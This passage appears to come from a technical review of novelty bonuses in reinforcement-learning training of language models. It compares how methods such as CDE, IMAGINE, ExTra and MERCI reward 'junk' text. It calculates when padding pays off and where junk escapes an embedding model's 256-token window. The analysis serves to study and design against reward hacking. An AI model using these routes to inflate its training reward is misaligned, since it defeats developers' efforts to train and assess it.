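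An ablation on the easier Countdown task gives the clearest evidence on whether to limit the bonus to wrong answers. A bonus for all responses raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Limiting the bonus to wrong answers raised accuracy to 70.7%, and adding it after the advantage calculation raised accuracy to 71.3%. The standard deviations were around 2 points, so the benefit of the limit could be due to chance.

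Gao and colleagues take IMAGINE's longer responses as a sign of more complex reasoning, but padding would lengthen them too. They note that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones in all their methods, so a bonus for wrong answers may indirectly favour longer ones.

### What the same junk would earn

The rules differ most when every answer in a group is correct or every answer is wrong. The table covers a group of eight in which junk makes one response the most novel and the other seven are tied with one another. It gives the junk response's advantage with each bonus at full strength. For CDE, the junk raises the response's bonus to the cap, while the others earn 0.2. For ExTra, the junk response has a novelty of 0.25, and other correct responses have 0.05.

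| Method | All wrong | Half correct, junk in a wrong answer | Half correct, junk in a correct answer | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| MERCI | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| CDE with GRPO | +2.65 | −0.90 | +1.10 | +2.65 |
| IMAGINE | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| ExTra | 0 | −1 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Maniparambil and colleagues' bonus | 0 | −1 | +1.33 | +2.65 |

CDE and Maniparambil and colleagues' method both add the bonus before standardizing. They look cautious in a mixed group, but when the outcome rewards are all equal, standardizing turns a small difference in novelty into a full-sized advantage. In the last column, the seven clean solutions would have advantages of −0.38 under either method, so training would discourage them although they are correct. Maniparambil and colleagues limit the bonus to 20% of the maximum reward to keep it from dominating, but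 this limit has no effect in such a group. ExTra and MERCI avoid the problem by adding the bonus after standardizing.

In the half-correct group, adding junk to a correct answer under MERCI changes its advantage from +1 to +1.5 if the answer stays correct and to −0.5 if it doesn't. If the rest of the group is held fixed, junk raises the expected advantage as long as it spoils fewer than 25% of these answers. This break-even point is about 14% under Maniparambil and colleagues' rule, 9% under ExTra and 5% under CDE. Combining MERCI's cap with a correctness gate would lower its break-even point only from 25% to 20%.

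Rare characters in the middle of a calculation might well spoil that many answers, but a block of code after the solution is complete, as in the earlier logarithm problem, would spoil almost none. If junk spoils 1% of answers, a developer with a gate would have to limit the bonus to about 0.02 in this group to make the junk unprofitable, and a bonus that small probably wouldn't encourage useful exploration either.

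IMAGINE is the exception because it gives no bonus for a correct answer. Junk can only hurt a response that would have been correct, but it can help one that would have been wrong anyway, which on a hard problem is nearly every response. The choice between a gate and a bonus for wrong answers therefore determines whether junk can raise the reward on easy problems, where the model already does well, or on hard ones.

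### Scoring whole responses

IMAGINE and ExTra also give each response a single novelty score, so no individual token can earn a bonus by itself. Gao and colleagues chose this mainly to save computation and to avoid favouring long texts. Hu and colleagues wanted a measure that recognizes a reworded solution as the same solution. They compared three measures of novelty, with the rest of ExTra unchanged:

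| Measure of novelty | Single answers | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal under the policy | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| New four-token phrases | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| Distance between embeddings | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Embeddings did best, especially on pass@16, which fits the idea that new phrases are often just paraphrases. But they added about 200 seconds to each training step, or 14 hours over the 250 steps, while counting phrases added about 37 seconds per step.

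A small amount of junk does little to an embedding. As a rough model, treat the embedding of a response as an average of two unrelated directions, one for the solution and one for the junk, weighted by length. If the memory contains the same solution without junk, the bonus is:

| Share of the response that is junk | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 |
| 20% | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.29 |

If the embedding model read the whole response, junk would have to fill a large part of it to earn much. But all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model Hu and colleagues used, reads only about the first 256 word pieces by default, and their training responses could run to 4,096 tokens. Unless they changed this setting, code at the end of a long solution would not affect the bonus, while 50 tokens of junk at the start would make up about 20% of what the model reads.

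ExTra's use of the closest match is another safeguard. If two responses contain the same solution and the same junk, they are near-copies, so neither earns much bonus. Under MERCI, two such responses in a group of eight could both score well above the average. But ExTra keeps a separate memory for each problem, so a habit that no longer earns a bonus on one problem can still earn one the first time it appears on another.

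IMAGINE's score is easier to influence. Its two small networks detect only that a text differs from those the predictor was trained on, and they don't need to represent what the text means to do this. A solution with an unusual block of code therefore differs in the same sense as one with an unusual idea. IMAGINE also gives one bonus to the entire response, which reinforces the ordinary steps and the mistakes along with whatever made the text look new.
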